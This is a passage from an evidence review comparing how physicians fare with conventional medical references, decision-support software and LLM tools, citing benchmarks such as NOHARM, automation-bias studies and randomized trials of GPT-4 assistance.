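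OpenEvidence also helped design the data collection for the study it won, drew the sample of questions, ran the survey and paid the graders. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured the tool more strongly than the others did, giving it a lead on accuracy of 33.8 points, compared with 22.6. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, although Patel and Jena also worked with its staff on the JAMA analysis of its questions. The statistician settled the analysis in advance and did not know which system was which.

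These safeguards protect the calculations better than they protect the choice of questions and graders, which OpenEvidence handled. But Feng and colleagues have released every question, answer and rating, so a sceptical team could have new specialists mark the same answers. Outside teams can't do this with the NYU questions because they are not public.

### How often could the advice cause serious harm?

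Both studies show which answers physicians prefer. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* to measure how dangerous an answer would be if someone followed it. They built it from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient, and substantially revised it in July 2026.

The team selected 100 of 4,356 consultations at Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients. They asked eight LLMs to list good and bad things a doctor might do in each case, and merged the results into 4,249 possible actions. Three board-certified physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9. An action rated 7 or more is one the doctor should take, and leaving it out is an *error of omission*. An action rated 3 or less is one the doctor should not take, and recommending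 it is an *error of commission*. For a simple urinary infection, a good plan would include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, while a bad one might include opioids or a trip to the emergency room.

The physicians also rated how badly a patient could be hurt, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. An LLM compared each system's plan with the list of actions. Its marking agreed with the physicians' marking about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78).

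The revised benchmark covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search for documents before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had at least one error that could cause severe harm. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. A doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of any system tested.

The first version, from 2025, put the upper end at 22.2% of cases and the share of omissions at about three quarters. The 2026 figures are higher, but the researchers changed the test and kept some older models in it for comparison, so the increase does not show that LLMs have become more dangerous.

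The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, and as a group they outperformed the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best freely downloadable model. According to Fortune (2026), the July tests also included two newer general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and Doximity's Ask assistant ranked first. Mullie (2026) promotes this result on Doximity's blog in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claims first place for its own tool in the same benchmark. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools, so neither claim is good evidence that one is more accurate than the others.

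This result is stronger support for OpenEvidence's position than the company's own study. The researchers report no payments from the companies behind the clinical tools, and Rodman, a senior author, consults for Google DeepMind, whose models did worse. They also kept part of the benchmark secret and checked for memorised answers. Two models they deliberately trained on the public cases scored almost perfectly on those cases but much worse on the secret ones, a pattern that none of the tested systems showed.

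Some of the clinical tools' advantage may come from their built-in instructions. When the researchers added a prompt asking for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because their makers had already tuned them for this kind of answer. The clinical tools did better than the general models with or without the prompt, but a physician who uses a general chatbot can apparently get safer advice by asking for a full plan.

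### What the harm figures count

The 24.6% rate assumes that the doctor carries out the plan exactly as written and adds nothing, so it does not mean that one patient in four would come to serious harm. The marking was also strict, and actions that a plan implied but did not state often counted as missing. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

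The emphasis on completeness matters when choosing a tool. Wu and colleagues measured two things separately. *Precision* is the share of a system's recommendations that experts considered appropriate, and *recall* is the share of appropriate actions that the system recommended, with more serious errors weighted more heavily in both. A plan with two excellent suggestions and eight missing ones has high precision and low recall. Their main score, F1, combines the two:

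F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision, so their recommendations were more reliable than their coverage of what the patient needed. A surgeon who asks only whether dabigatran is safe at a clearance of 25 needs precision. If he asks how to manage the patient's atrial fibrillation, recall matters just as much, because a plan that doesn't mention her antifungal drug could leave her with dangerous levels of apixaban.

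The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so the score does not directly penalise expensive or pointless tests. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to general chatbots, told Spichak that following every recommendation it made for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources". A tool that suggests more could therefore score well on this benchmark and still be tiresome to use.

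The cases came from outpatients with puzzling but mostly non-urgent problems, and most of the raters worked at academic hospitals. The results may not apply to emergency departments, or to routine visits where the main risk is unnecessary testing or treatment.

### How physicians with conventional references compare

In the first version of NOHARM, ten physicians worked through some of the cases using conventional resources. Their plans were less safe than the best LLM's and less complete than the average LLM's. They were about as good as the LLMs at avoiding inappropriate actions.

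Ten is a small number, but the 2026 version had similar results. In a trial with 101 generalist physicians, those who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those limited to conventional resources, and many AI systems working alone scored higher than either group.

The scores suggest that a physician with a good reference still misses things that an LLM would have mentioned, but they do not show that UpToDate is less accurate than an LLM. A low score could mean that the reference was wrong, or that the physician never found the right page, or read it but did not write the advice down. LLMs also tend to write out everything, while a busy doctor may leave out advice she would give the patient in person.

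The scores also aren't enough to determine how much physicians should rely on an LLM, because separate averages don't show how often the LLM is right where the physician is wrong, or the reverse. In the NOHARM trial, physicians and GPT-5.4 made different mistakes, so a plan that combined the physician's own ideas with everything the LLM had suggested would have scored higher than either one's plan. This gives physicians good reason to consult the LLM even on cases they could manage alone, and not to discard their own plans when it responds.

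### Different sources, different errors

Suppose new evidence shows that the usual apixaban dose is too high for patients whose kidney function is as poor as that of the woman in the earlier example. Until the editors of a reference revise its page, every subscriber will read the old dose. But the page shows when it was last updated, which gives the physician a reason to look for something newer. A reader who notices the mistake can also report it, and the correction then reaches every subscriber.

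A general chatbot can give the old dose too, because its training ended on a certain date and most of what it learned about apixaban predates the new evidence. Its reply usually has no date. If one physician spots the error, the next may still get the same error in different words. A tool that searches the literature before answering can find the new evidence, but only if the search picks it out from the older papers.

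Missing information is harder to notice in an LLM's answer than in a reference. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted source looks just like a complete one. A physician who reads a general page on atrial fibrillation knows that he must consider the patient's other drugs himself. But if he tells an LLM that the patient takes an antifungal and the answer doesn't mention it, he may conclude that the antifungal doesn't matter.

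LLMs can also invent information, such as the nonexistent papers that German trainees described to Dreher and colleagues. Editors of conventional references can misread a trial or print a wrong number, but they are unlikely to cite a paper that doesn't exist. LLM tools that retrieve documents before answering should be less likely to invent sources, because they can cite what they retrieved.

Irrelevant details can also affect the quality of LLMs' advice. Wu and colleagues wrote ten variations of each case, for example by adding to the patient's medical history, and specialists confirmed that the changes should not alter the recommendations. Every model did worse on the variations, though the clinical tools declined less than the general ones. A physician who has had good answers from an LLM about atrial fibrillation therefore cannot assume that the next will be as good, even if the new patient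 differs only in ways that should not matter, whereas the text of a reference page does not change with such details.

| Source | Typical error | What might alert the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Edited reference page | Out-of-date advice, or nothing on this combination of problems | The date on the page, or the visible lack of a relevant passage |
| PubMed or Google search | The decisive paper is far down the list or missing from it | Results that conflict, or that concern other kinds of patient |
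| General chatbot | A missing step, an invented fact or an old recommendation | Often nothing, unless the physician already knows the answer |
| LLM that retrieves documents | A missing step, a missed paper or a misreported one | The cited paper, if the physician opens it |

Physicians can catch a wrong dose or an invented trial by checking an LLM's answer against a trusted reference, as most of the German trainees did. They are less likely to catch the omissions that made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, because a missing step gives them nothing to look up. To find one, they would have to work out their own plan first or read the whole guideline, which is the work they hoped to avoid by using the LLM.

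## How did physicians rely on references and decision support before LLMs?

Checking a chatbot's dose in a trusted reference protects the patient only if the physician ends up with the right dose. From around 2000, researchers tested how often clinicians got the right answer from references by having them answer questions, look up the answers and respond again. Clinicians usually got more answers right after looking them up, but they also changed some right answers to wrong ones. Diagnostic and prescribing software had similar effects in experiments. In daily practice, though, physicians dismissed a large share of their software's drug warnings, including many they should have heeded.

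### Looking up the answer

Much of the early research used MEDLINE, the database of journal articles that makes up most of PubMed. In *Factors associated with success in searching MEDLINE and applying evidence*, Hersh, Crabtree and colleagues (2002) gave 45 medical students and 21 nurse practitioner students five clinical questions each and access to MEDLINE and a university library. Both groups got about 32% of the questions right before searching. Afterwards, the medical students got 51.6% right and the nurse practitioner students got 34.7%.

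The two groups' searches had similar precision and recall, measured this time by the relevant papers they found, and neither measure was associated with answering correctly. The nurse practitioner students therefore seem to have had trouble after the search, when they had to read the papers and apply them to the question.

Experienced clinicians gained more in an Australian experiment by Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005), in *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?* The 75 participants were 26 hospital doctors, 18 family practitioners and 31 clinical nurse consultants, who are senior specialist nurses. They had 80 minutes to answer eight questions with an online search system and had to find documents to support each answer. According to *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, which describes the same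 experiment, one question was whether evidence supports putting ventilation tubes in the ears of a child with normal hearing. (It does not.)

The share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%. Clinicians corrected a mistake in 33% of the 600 answers and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7%. The most common outcome, at 40%, was a wrong answer that stayed wrong after the search. Before searching, nurses answered 17% of questions correctly, hospital doctors 35% and family practitioners 41%, but Westbrook found no significant difference between them afterward. The system helped the group with the lowest initial score most, whereas in Hersh's experiment two groups began with similar scores and ended with very different ones.

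In both experiments, researchers told people which system to use. McKibbon and Fridsma (2006), in *Effectiveness of Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources*, instead visited 23 primary care physicians in their offices and let them use whatever resources they normally used. Each physician answered 23 multiple-choice questions and then picked two to look up. Of these 46 answers, 18 were right before searching and 19 were right afterwards, because the physicians corrected six wrong answers but changed five right answers to wrong ones.

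Only eleven answers changed, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The result is a reason not to assume that physicians' favourite references serve them well, though it does not show that looking things up is useless. *Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources do not Guarantee Accuracy* (Preddie, 2008), a critical review of the experiment, reports that summaries such as UpToDate and the Cochrane reviews made up 39.2% of the resources the physicians used, MEDLINE 35.7% and internet resources such as Google 22.6%. Google and Cochrane gave the right answer about half the time, while UpToDate and PubMed were more often associated with wrong answers. Each of these comparisons rests on very few searches, and physicians may have gone to UpToDate with the harder questions.

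McKibbon and Fridsma suggested several causes for the reversals, including poor searches, lack of time and automation bias. Preddie objects that they did not ask why physicians accepted the answers they found, so the causes are guesses. She also points out that most participants belonged to a programme in which physicians rate published research. Such physicians probably use the literature better than most of their colleagues.

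A later experiment had a much worse result. In *Investigating the role of internet-based educational application in the dental sciences*, dental clinicians and students searched the internet, and 12.8% corrected their answers and 30.5% changed them to wrong ones. The paper describes these categories loosely, so the figures are a weak basis for any general claim.

### How much comes from the search itself?

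In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) asked 110 primary care physicians 14 yes-or-no questions about treatment, such as whether patients with asthma should double their inhaled steroid as a first step when symptoms flare up (they should not). Nearly all the physicians then searched PubMed for four of the questions, two they had got right and two they had got wrong, without knowing which were which. Finally, they answered all 14 again, which made it possible to estimate how many answers would have changed on a second look without any search.

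A PubMed filter that favours well-designed studies made no significant difference, so results from searches with and without it can be combined. After searching, physicians corrected 84 of their 218 wrong answers (39%) and abandoned 41 of their 222 right ones (18%). On the questions they did not search, they corrected about 10% of their wrong answers and abandoned about 6% of their right ones. So roughly a quarter of the corrections and a third of the harmful changes would probably have happened without PubMed.

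Physicians would also gain less from looking everything up than the experiment suggests. Searching raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but the researchers had arranged for physicians to search equal numbers of questions they had answered right and wrong. Across all 14 questions, physicians initially answered 62% correctly. If they had searched every question and changed their answers at the same rates, they would have reached only about 65%, because they would have had more right answers to change to wrong ones.

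A physician can avoid most of that loss by looking up only the questions she is unsure about. To do this, she has to know when she is likely to be wrong, but the physicians in McKibbon and Fridsma's study seemed unable to tell when they needed to search.

Some of the reversals may come from weak research. McKibbon and colleagues asked the physicians to pick from the first twenty results the three articles that mattered most to each answer. Only 47% of the original treatment studies and 34% of the reviews they picked met the researchers' standards for sound methods. These physicians belonged to the research-rating programme, so they had more practice than most physicians at judging studies.

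The paper also cites two earlier MEDLINE experiments by Hersh's group, reporting harmful reversals in 4.5% and 10.5% of answers without making clear which rate belongs to which experiment. In another earlier experiment it describes, 33 emergency medicine residents searched Google. They gave more right answers afterwards, but also slightly more wrong ones, and became much more confident. Right and wrong answers can both increase if people who had no answer before searching give one afterwards.

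### What readers bring to a reference

Two physicians can read the same UpToDate page and draw different conclusions from it. Lau and Coiera (2007), in *Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?*, reanalyzed the records of Westbrook's 75 clinicians to see what had shaped their final answers. They estimated whether each document led readers toward a right or wrong answer by checking whether the people who read it tended to answer correctly. Then they compared each clinician's final answer with the documents that clinician had opened.

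Clinicians' beliefs before the search significantly affected their answers afterward (p < 0.001), which psychologists call *anchoring*. For example, a surgeon already convinced that a full dose of dabigatran is safe may read a page about kidney function and remember only the sentences that support his view. Lau and Coiera also looked for an *order effect*, in which a document has more influence because of when someone reads it. They found none among the clinicians (p = 0.76), but did find one in a separate experiment with 227 undergraduates who answered consumer health questions (p = 0.026).

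Anchoring is not always a mistake, because a physician may have good grounds for a first answer. The experiment may also have strengthened anchoring by making clinicians commit to an answer before they searched. But the result shows that consulting a written reference does not prevent physicians from being misled by their own assumptions.

Montagna, Chiabrando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems on Medical Students' Case-Solving Performance* that a chatbot follows the student's line of reasoning, which works well if the student is on the right track and can be disastrous otherwise. They write that guidelines and UpToDate, by contrast, "appear almost immune to reader-introduced bias and misinterpretation". A page cannot change to suit its reader, but the prior beliefs of Lau and Coiera's clinicians still affected the answers they took from ordinary documents.

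Montagna and colleagues split a class of sixteen final-year medical students in Milan into three groups and gave each group the same fictional patient. One group used guidelines, one used UpToDate and one used ChatGPT (version 3.5). Four internists scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which resource each group had used. The guideline group averaged 4.0, the ChatGPT group 3.7 and the UpToDate group 3.3. Only the difference between guidelines and UpToDate was statistically significant.

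Each group submitted one joint answer to each question, so one strong student could have decided the ranking. The students also gave no answers before consulting their source, so how far they relied on it cannot be judged from the scores. When asked which tests to order, the UpToDate group gave the most complete answers (4.3) but the least accurate (3.0). The graders counted overly broad answers as less accurate, and the students may have copied a page's general list of tests without narrowing it to suit this patient.

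Readers of conventional references do not always check a second source either. *Understanding medical student evidence-based medicine information seeking in an authentic clinical simulation* describes 72 medical students who had ten minutes to look up a clinical question. Fifty-eight found an answer, right or wrong, in the first source they used, and 37 of those (64%) stopped there. Practising clinicians use a wider range of sources over time. In a survey of 14,544 clinicians cited in *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, three quarters had used more than one source of evidence, though they may not have checked one against another.

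Familiarity seems to help readers choose sources. *The Influence of Medical Expertise and Information Search Skills* compared medical students and residents with computer science students, who were better at searching but knew less medicine. The medical group used more credible websites and found more relevant information, partly because their medical search terms led them to sites they already knew. They were also more confident in their answers. Recognising a publisher is a sensible shortcut if its pages are reliable, but it doesn't help a physician much in judging whether a page fits a particular patient.

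### Advice from software

Decision support systems can give advice about an individual patient, so they resemble LLMs more than reference pages do. *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and colleagues, 1999) tested two programs, QMR and ILIAD, that list possible diagnoses when a user enters a patient's findings. The 216 participants were divided equally among medical students, residents and faculty physicians. Each worked through nine difficult written cases, listing possible diagnoses before and after using one of the programs.

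Students, residents and faculty listed the right diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using a diagnostic program and 45.4% after. They dropped a right diagnosis in about 6% of cases after using the program, so they must have added one in about 12%. The students benefited more than the residents and faculty. These programs depended heavily on their users, who had to decide which findings mattered and enter them in terms the program recognised.

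Electrocardiogram machines print an interpretation next to the heart tracing, so physicians get it without extra effort. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 internal medicine residents read tracings with and without the machine's interpretation. Correct interpretations raised the share of findings that residents identified correctly from 53.1% to 68.1%. With incorrect interpretations, the share fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

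The residents' agreement with the machine's mistakes is clearer evidence of its influence. Tsai and colleagues found that residents made the same mistake as the machine 34.6% of the time when they could not see its interpretation, and 67.7% of the time when they could (p < 0.0001). The first figure is a baseline, so the machine's influence explains only part of the agreement.

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed 74 studies and pooled experiments that compared people who received wrong advice from decision support with people who received no advice. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). At that ratio, physicians who would decide wrongly in 40 of 100 such cases unaided would decide wrongly in about 50 with the wrong advice. The ratio applies only to cases where the advice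 is wrong, so it does not mean that decision support makes physicians worse overall.

The same three researchers then ran an experiment, published in 2014. Twenty-six British GPs wrote prescriptions for 20 hypothetical patients, saw simulated computer advice for each one, and could then change what they had prescribed. The advice was wrong for six of the patients. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3% after the GPs saw the advice. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. Less experienced GPs switched more often. Switching was associated with trust in this system but not with trust in decision support generally.

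These totals give a rough estimate of the two fractions that Schemmer and colleagues defined. If the GPs' own accuracy was about the same whether the advice was right or wrong, they accepted correct advice about 38% of the time when their own answer was wrong (RAIR) and kept their right answer against wrong advice about 66% of the time (RSR). The two add up to 104%, barely above the 100% expected of someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. So the GPs may have gained accuracy mainly because most of the advice was right. The estimate would change if the six patients with wrong advice were unusually hard or easy.

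A missing warning can also mislead physicians. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine written patient scenarios on a simulated system. The system warned of real prescribing errors in some scenarios, missed them or raised false alarms in others, and gave no support in the rest. In the simplest scenarios, correct warnings reduced the share of students who missed an error by 38.3 percentage points compared with no support, but when the system was on and failed to warn them, that share rose by 33.3 points.

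The students also acted on false alarms, about two thirds of them in the simplest cases and about half in the complex ones. They could check the alerts against a drug reference in the system. More complex cases and interruptions did not make them rely on the system more, which counts against the idea that people follow software mainly because they are too busy to think.

### Questions not looked up and warnings dismissed

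Experiments that require everyone to consult a source leave out physicians who never open one. *Protocol for the Quick Clinical study* reports that clinicians pursue answers to only about 30% to 55% of the questions that come up with patients. Failing to look up an answer is under-reliance when a reference would have corrected a mistake, but RAIR does not count it because the physician never sees the advice.

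Lack of time is probably one reason. In *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform* (Ejaz, Tsui and colleagues, 2025), a researcher shadowed junior doctors caring for emergency admissions in a Welsh hospital. Over ten shifts with their usual resources, the doctors made 67 searches, averaging 41 seconds each. Medication was the most common topic, and eleven searches went through Google. The physicians in McKibbon and Fridsma's study had spent about six or seven minutes on each question, so even their modest results came from more careful searching than the Welsh doctors had time for.

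In many hospitals, physicians also override most of the drug alerts they see. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates between 49% and 96% in the studies they reviewed. A physician might see a warning about an interaction she already knows about, or about a drug the patient has taken for years without trouble. After enough of these, she may click past the next one without reading it, a problem known as *alert fatigue*.

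Whether she is wrong to do so depends on the alert. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers then judged whether a sample of the overrides had been appropriate, and 53% had. The average conceals an enormous difference between types of alert:

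| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of those overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. Many allergy alerts come from old or vague entries in the record, whereas a kidney alert usually rests on a recent blood test. The second row applies to the woman who needs an anticoagulant. A physician in the habit of dismissing alerts could easily dismiss a warning that her kidneys cannot clear dabigatran.

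The number of alerts also matters. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 primary care clinicians. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The researchers found no sign that clinicians steadily lost interest in a newly introduced alert, so fewer and better alerts might help more than urging physicians to pay attention.

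Lyell's students obeyed most false alarms, whereas practising physicians dismiss many real ones. This may be because the students were less experienced, saw only a few alerts, and knew that someone was studying their prescriptions. A physician on a ward may have seen a hundred poor alerts from the same system that month. Her reliance depends partly on how accurate the system has been, so findings from a short experiment with unfamiliar software may not hold after a year of use.

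A physician can also consult a reference when she is ready for an answer, whereas an alert interrupts her after she has decided what to order. An LLM that she opens to ask a question is like a reference in this respect. One that displays comments on her orders inside the patient record would be more like an alert, and she might come to ignore it for the same reasons.

### Corrections and reversals compared

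The table shows how often people corrected or abandoned their first answers in the experiments that recorded answers before and after. The last two columns are calculated from the published results, and Friedman's figures are approximate.

| Experiment | Source consulted | Right before and after | Corrected (% of all answers) | Reversed (% of all answers) | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers reversed |
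|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, 1999 | Diagnostic software | 39.5% → 45.4% | 12 | 6 | 20% | 15% |
| Hersh and colleagues, 2002 | MEDLINE | 32% → 52% (medical students); 32% → 35% (nurse practitioner students) | – | 4.5 or 10.5 | – | – |
| Westbrook and colleagues, 2005 | Online search system | 29% → 50% | 33 | 7 | 45% | 25% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma, 2006 | Physicians' own choice | 39% → 41% | 13 | 11 | 21% | 28% |
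| McKibbon and colleagues, 2013 | PubMed | 50% → 60% | 19 | 9 | 39% | 18% |
| Goddard and colleagues, 2014 | Simulated prescribing advice | 50% → 58% | 13 | 5 | 26% | 10% |

Harmful reversals, or changes from a right answer to a wrong one, made up about 5% to 11% of all answers, a fairly narrow range for such different sources. But this share depends partly on how many answers were right at first. Harmful reversals made up 7% of all answers in Westbrook's study and 9% in the 2013 PubMed experiment. Westbrook's clinicians had few right answers at first, though, and changed a quarter of them to wrong ones, compared with 18% in the PubMed experiment.

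The form of the questions also affects how many changes the table records. Changing the answer to a yes-or-no question always turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, but a physician choosing between several diagnoses can move from one wrong answer to another, which the table does not count as a change. The 2013 experiment used yes-or-no questions, so hesitant physicians would have produced more corrections and more reversals there than in Friedman's cases, even if they had been equally open to advice.

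The errors also had different causes. Goddard and colleagues planted errors in 30% of their advice, the programs in Friedman's study made their own mistakes, and people who searched MEDLINE could misread an accurate paper. Neither of the last two columns therefore gives a true RAIR or the complement of a true RSR. Someone who fails to correct a mistake after a search may have ignored good evidence or never found it.

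The figures in every row are too high by an unknown amount, because people change some answers simply by reconsidering them, and only the 2013 experiment also recorded changes to answers that people had not looked up. Its questions came from new systematic reviews that physicians had rated as newsworthy, and a well-informed doctor may be more likely to get such questions wrong than most others. A question about a standard dose might lead to fewer changed answers.

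These differences limit what we can conclude from comparing a reversal rate in an LLM experiment with one in this table. If physicians gave up 10% of their right answers after reading a chatbot's advice, that would match the rate for Goddard's GPs and be well below the rate for Westbrook's clinicians, but the chatbot might have been wrong less often. A fair comparison would give similar physicians the same questions and the same wrong advice, and vary only where the advice appeared to come from.

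## Do physicians decide better with an LLM than with conventional references?

Since late 2023, several research teams have randomly assigned physicians to work through the same written cases with or without an LLM. The earliest of the trials below found almost no benefit in diagnosis, and later ones found gains of about 7 to 28 percentage points. In most of them, physicians with an LLM could also use UpToDate, Google and their other usual references, so those trials measure what an LLM adds to these references, not whether it could replace them.

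### GPT-4 and difficult diagnoses

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 US physicians, mostly in internal medicine. Half could use GPT-4, then one of the strongest LLMs, as well as conventional references, and the other half could use any reference except an LLM. Everyone had an hour to work through up to six cases.

The cases came from a collection that researchers had used to test diagnostic software in 1994. They describe real patients and have never been published, so GPT-4's training data is unlikely to include them. The team also replaced terms that would reveal the answer. For example, "livedo reticularis", a skin pattern that points to a few specific diseases, became a "purple, red, lacy rash".

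For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which group had written it.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between cases and between physicians, the gain was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Physicians with GPT-4 were also somewhat more likely to name at least a plausible final diagnosis (odds ratio 1.9, confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0), though chance could explain this too.

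The team then gave GPT-4 the same cases without a physician. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional references. Physicians with access to it would have done much better by copying its answers, so on average they seem to have relied on it too little.

Two things weaken that reading. GPT-4's score comes from only three attempts at each of six cases, and its true lead could be from 2 to 30 points. The physicians also gave no answers before they consulted GPT-4, so they may have taken little of its advice, or taken a lot and lost most of what they gained from corrections by changing right answers to wrong ones.

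### A gain in treatment decisions

The same group also tested GPT-4 on management, which covers what to do for a patient as well as what is wrong. Management questions often have several defensible answers. If a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lung nodule in a hospital patient, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeated scans may suit someone who does not have long to live.

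*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to use GPT-4 plus conventional references or conventional references alone. The five cases revealed information in stages, as real cases do. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Scores were low in both groups because experts had listed many answers that could earn credit, and few physicians wrote down most of them.

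The gain was largest on diagnostic questions, at 12.1 points, and was about 6 points on management decisions. Physicians with GPT-4 also did better on factual recall questions, for which a reference page should work well, but that difference could be due to chance.

Physicians using the LLM also spent about two minutes longer on each case, roughly 13 minutes instead of 11 and a half. In Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said it would be worth finding out whether the LLM improves physicians' reasoning or merely makes them slow down and reflect. When the team adjusted for time, the gain fell only to 5.4 points. But the adjustment cannot fully separate physicians who took longer because the LLM raised new points from those who took longer because they were stuck. The researchers suggest adding a group asked to pause and reconsider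 without an LLM.

Answer length made more difference. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). This may understate the benefit, because answers also get longer when physicians add something important that GPT-4 brought up.

The marking scheme gave credit for right answers but deducted nothing for wrong ones. A physician who copied ten suggestions from GPT-4, seven good and three dangerous, would have scored as well as one who copied only the seven good ones. The team checked for this by rating the answers for potential harm. About the same share of answers could cause severe harm in both groups (7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without). Answers with a high likelihood of harm were slightly more common with GPT-4 (4.2% against 2.9%), and those with a medium likelihood were slightly less common (8.5% against 11.4%). GPT-4 helped physicians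 think of more good actions but did not make their plans noticeably safer.

GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it, so deferring to it more would not have raised their scores on average.

That tie is weak evidence about current models. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and has since replaced several times, on the management cases. Its median score was 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 41% for the physicians who had used GPT-4. A separate pair of physicians marked the new answers, so some of the difference may come from the marking. On the six diagnostic cases from the 2024 trial, o1-preview scored 97%, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's score, already close to the maximum.

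No physician used o1-preview in these experiments. If physicians using a model like it still scored in the forties on management, they would be ignoring a lot of good advice, whereas GPT-4 offered little good advice in the first place.

### Physicians trained to use an LLM

Physicians in both of Goh's trials had little or no training in using GPT-4. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at LUMS, a university in Lahore, recruited 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan for their trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, and trained them all beforehand. According to LUMS, the course lasted 20 hours and included how to recognise an LLM's mistakes.

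Qazi's team then randomly assigned the physicians to use either GPT-4o plus conventional references or conventional references alone, and gave them 75 minutes for up to six cases. The comparison group could use PubMed and Google, but not Google's AI Overviews, according to *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration.

Among the 58 physicians who finished the trial, the gap between the two groups was much larger than it had been among the Americans. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes a case.

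In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, both groups of physicians had training in AI, and only access to GPT-4o differed. The trial therefore cannot show that physicians need such training, as Qazi and colleagues conclude. To measure the effect of the training, they would have had to give GPT-4o to some physicians who had not taken the course.

Comparing the result with Goh's 2024 trial doesn't settle the matter either. The physicians in Pakistan used a newer model, and they had much more room to improve because they scored about 30 points lower than the Americans when neither group used an LLM. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it and about 39 points higher than those with conventional references. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone scored only 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional references.

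Even after 20 hours of training, physicians would have scored higher on average by copying the LLM. But they did better than the LLM in 31% of cases, which Qazi said involved warning signs and patient circumstances that the model seemed to have missed. Some of the 31% is probably chance, since both physicians' and LLMs' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Still, physicians who copied every answer would lose any real advantage they had in those cases. Qazi also warns that physicians may accept flawed output without question. His group later tested this risk with deliberately wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

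### Should the LLM answer before or after the physician?

Goh's disappointing result in 2024 prompted some of the same researchers to change the chatbot. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse a case, compare its conclusions with the clinician's, list the agreements and disagreements, and criticise each diagnosis. They tested it with 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, using the same six cases and marking scheme as the 2024 trial.

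In the *AI-first* group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the LLM and read its analysis before giving their own. In the *AI-second* group, 43 physicians first answered with conventional references, then pasted the case and their answers into the LLM, read its response, and kept or changed their answers.

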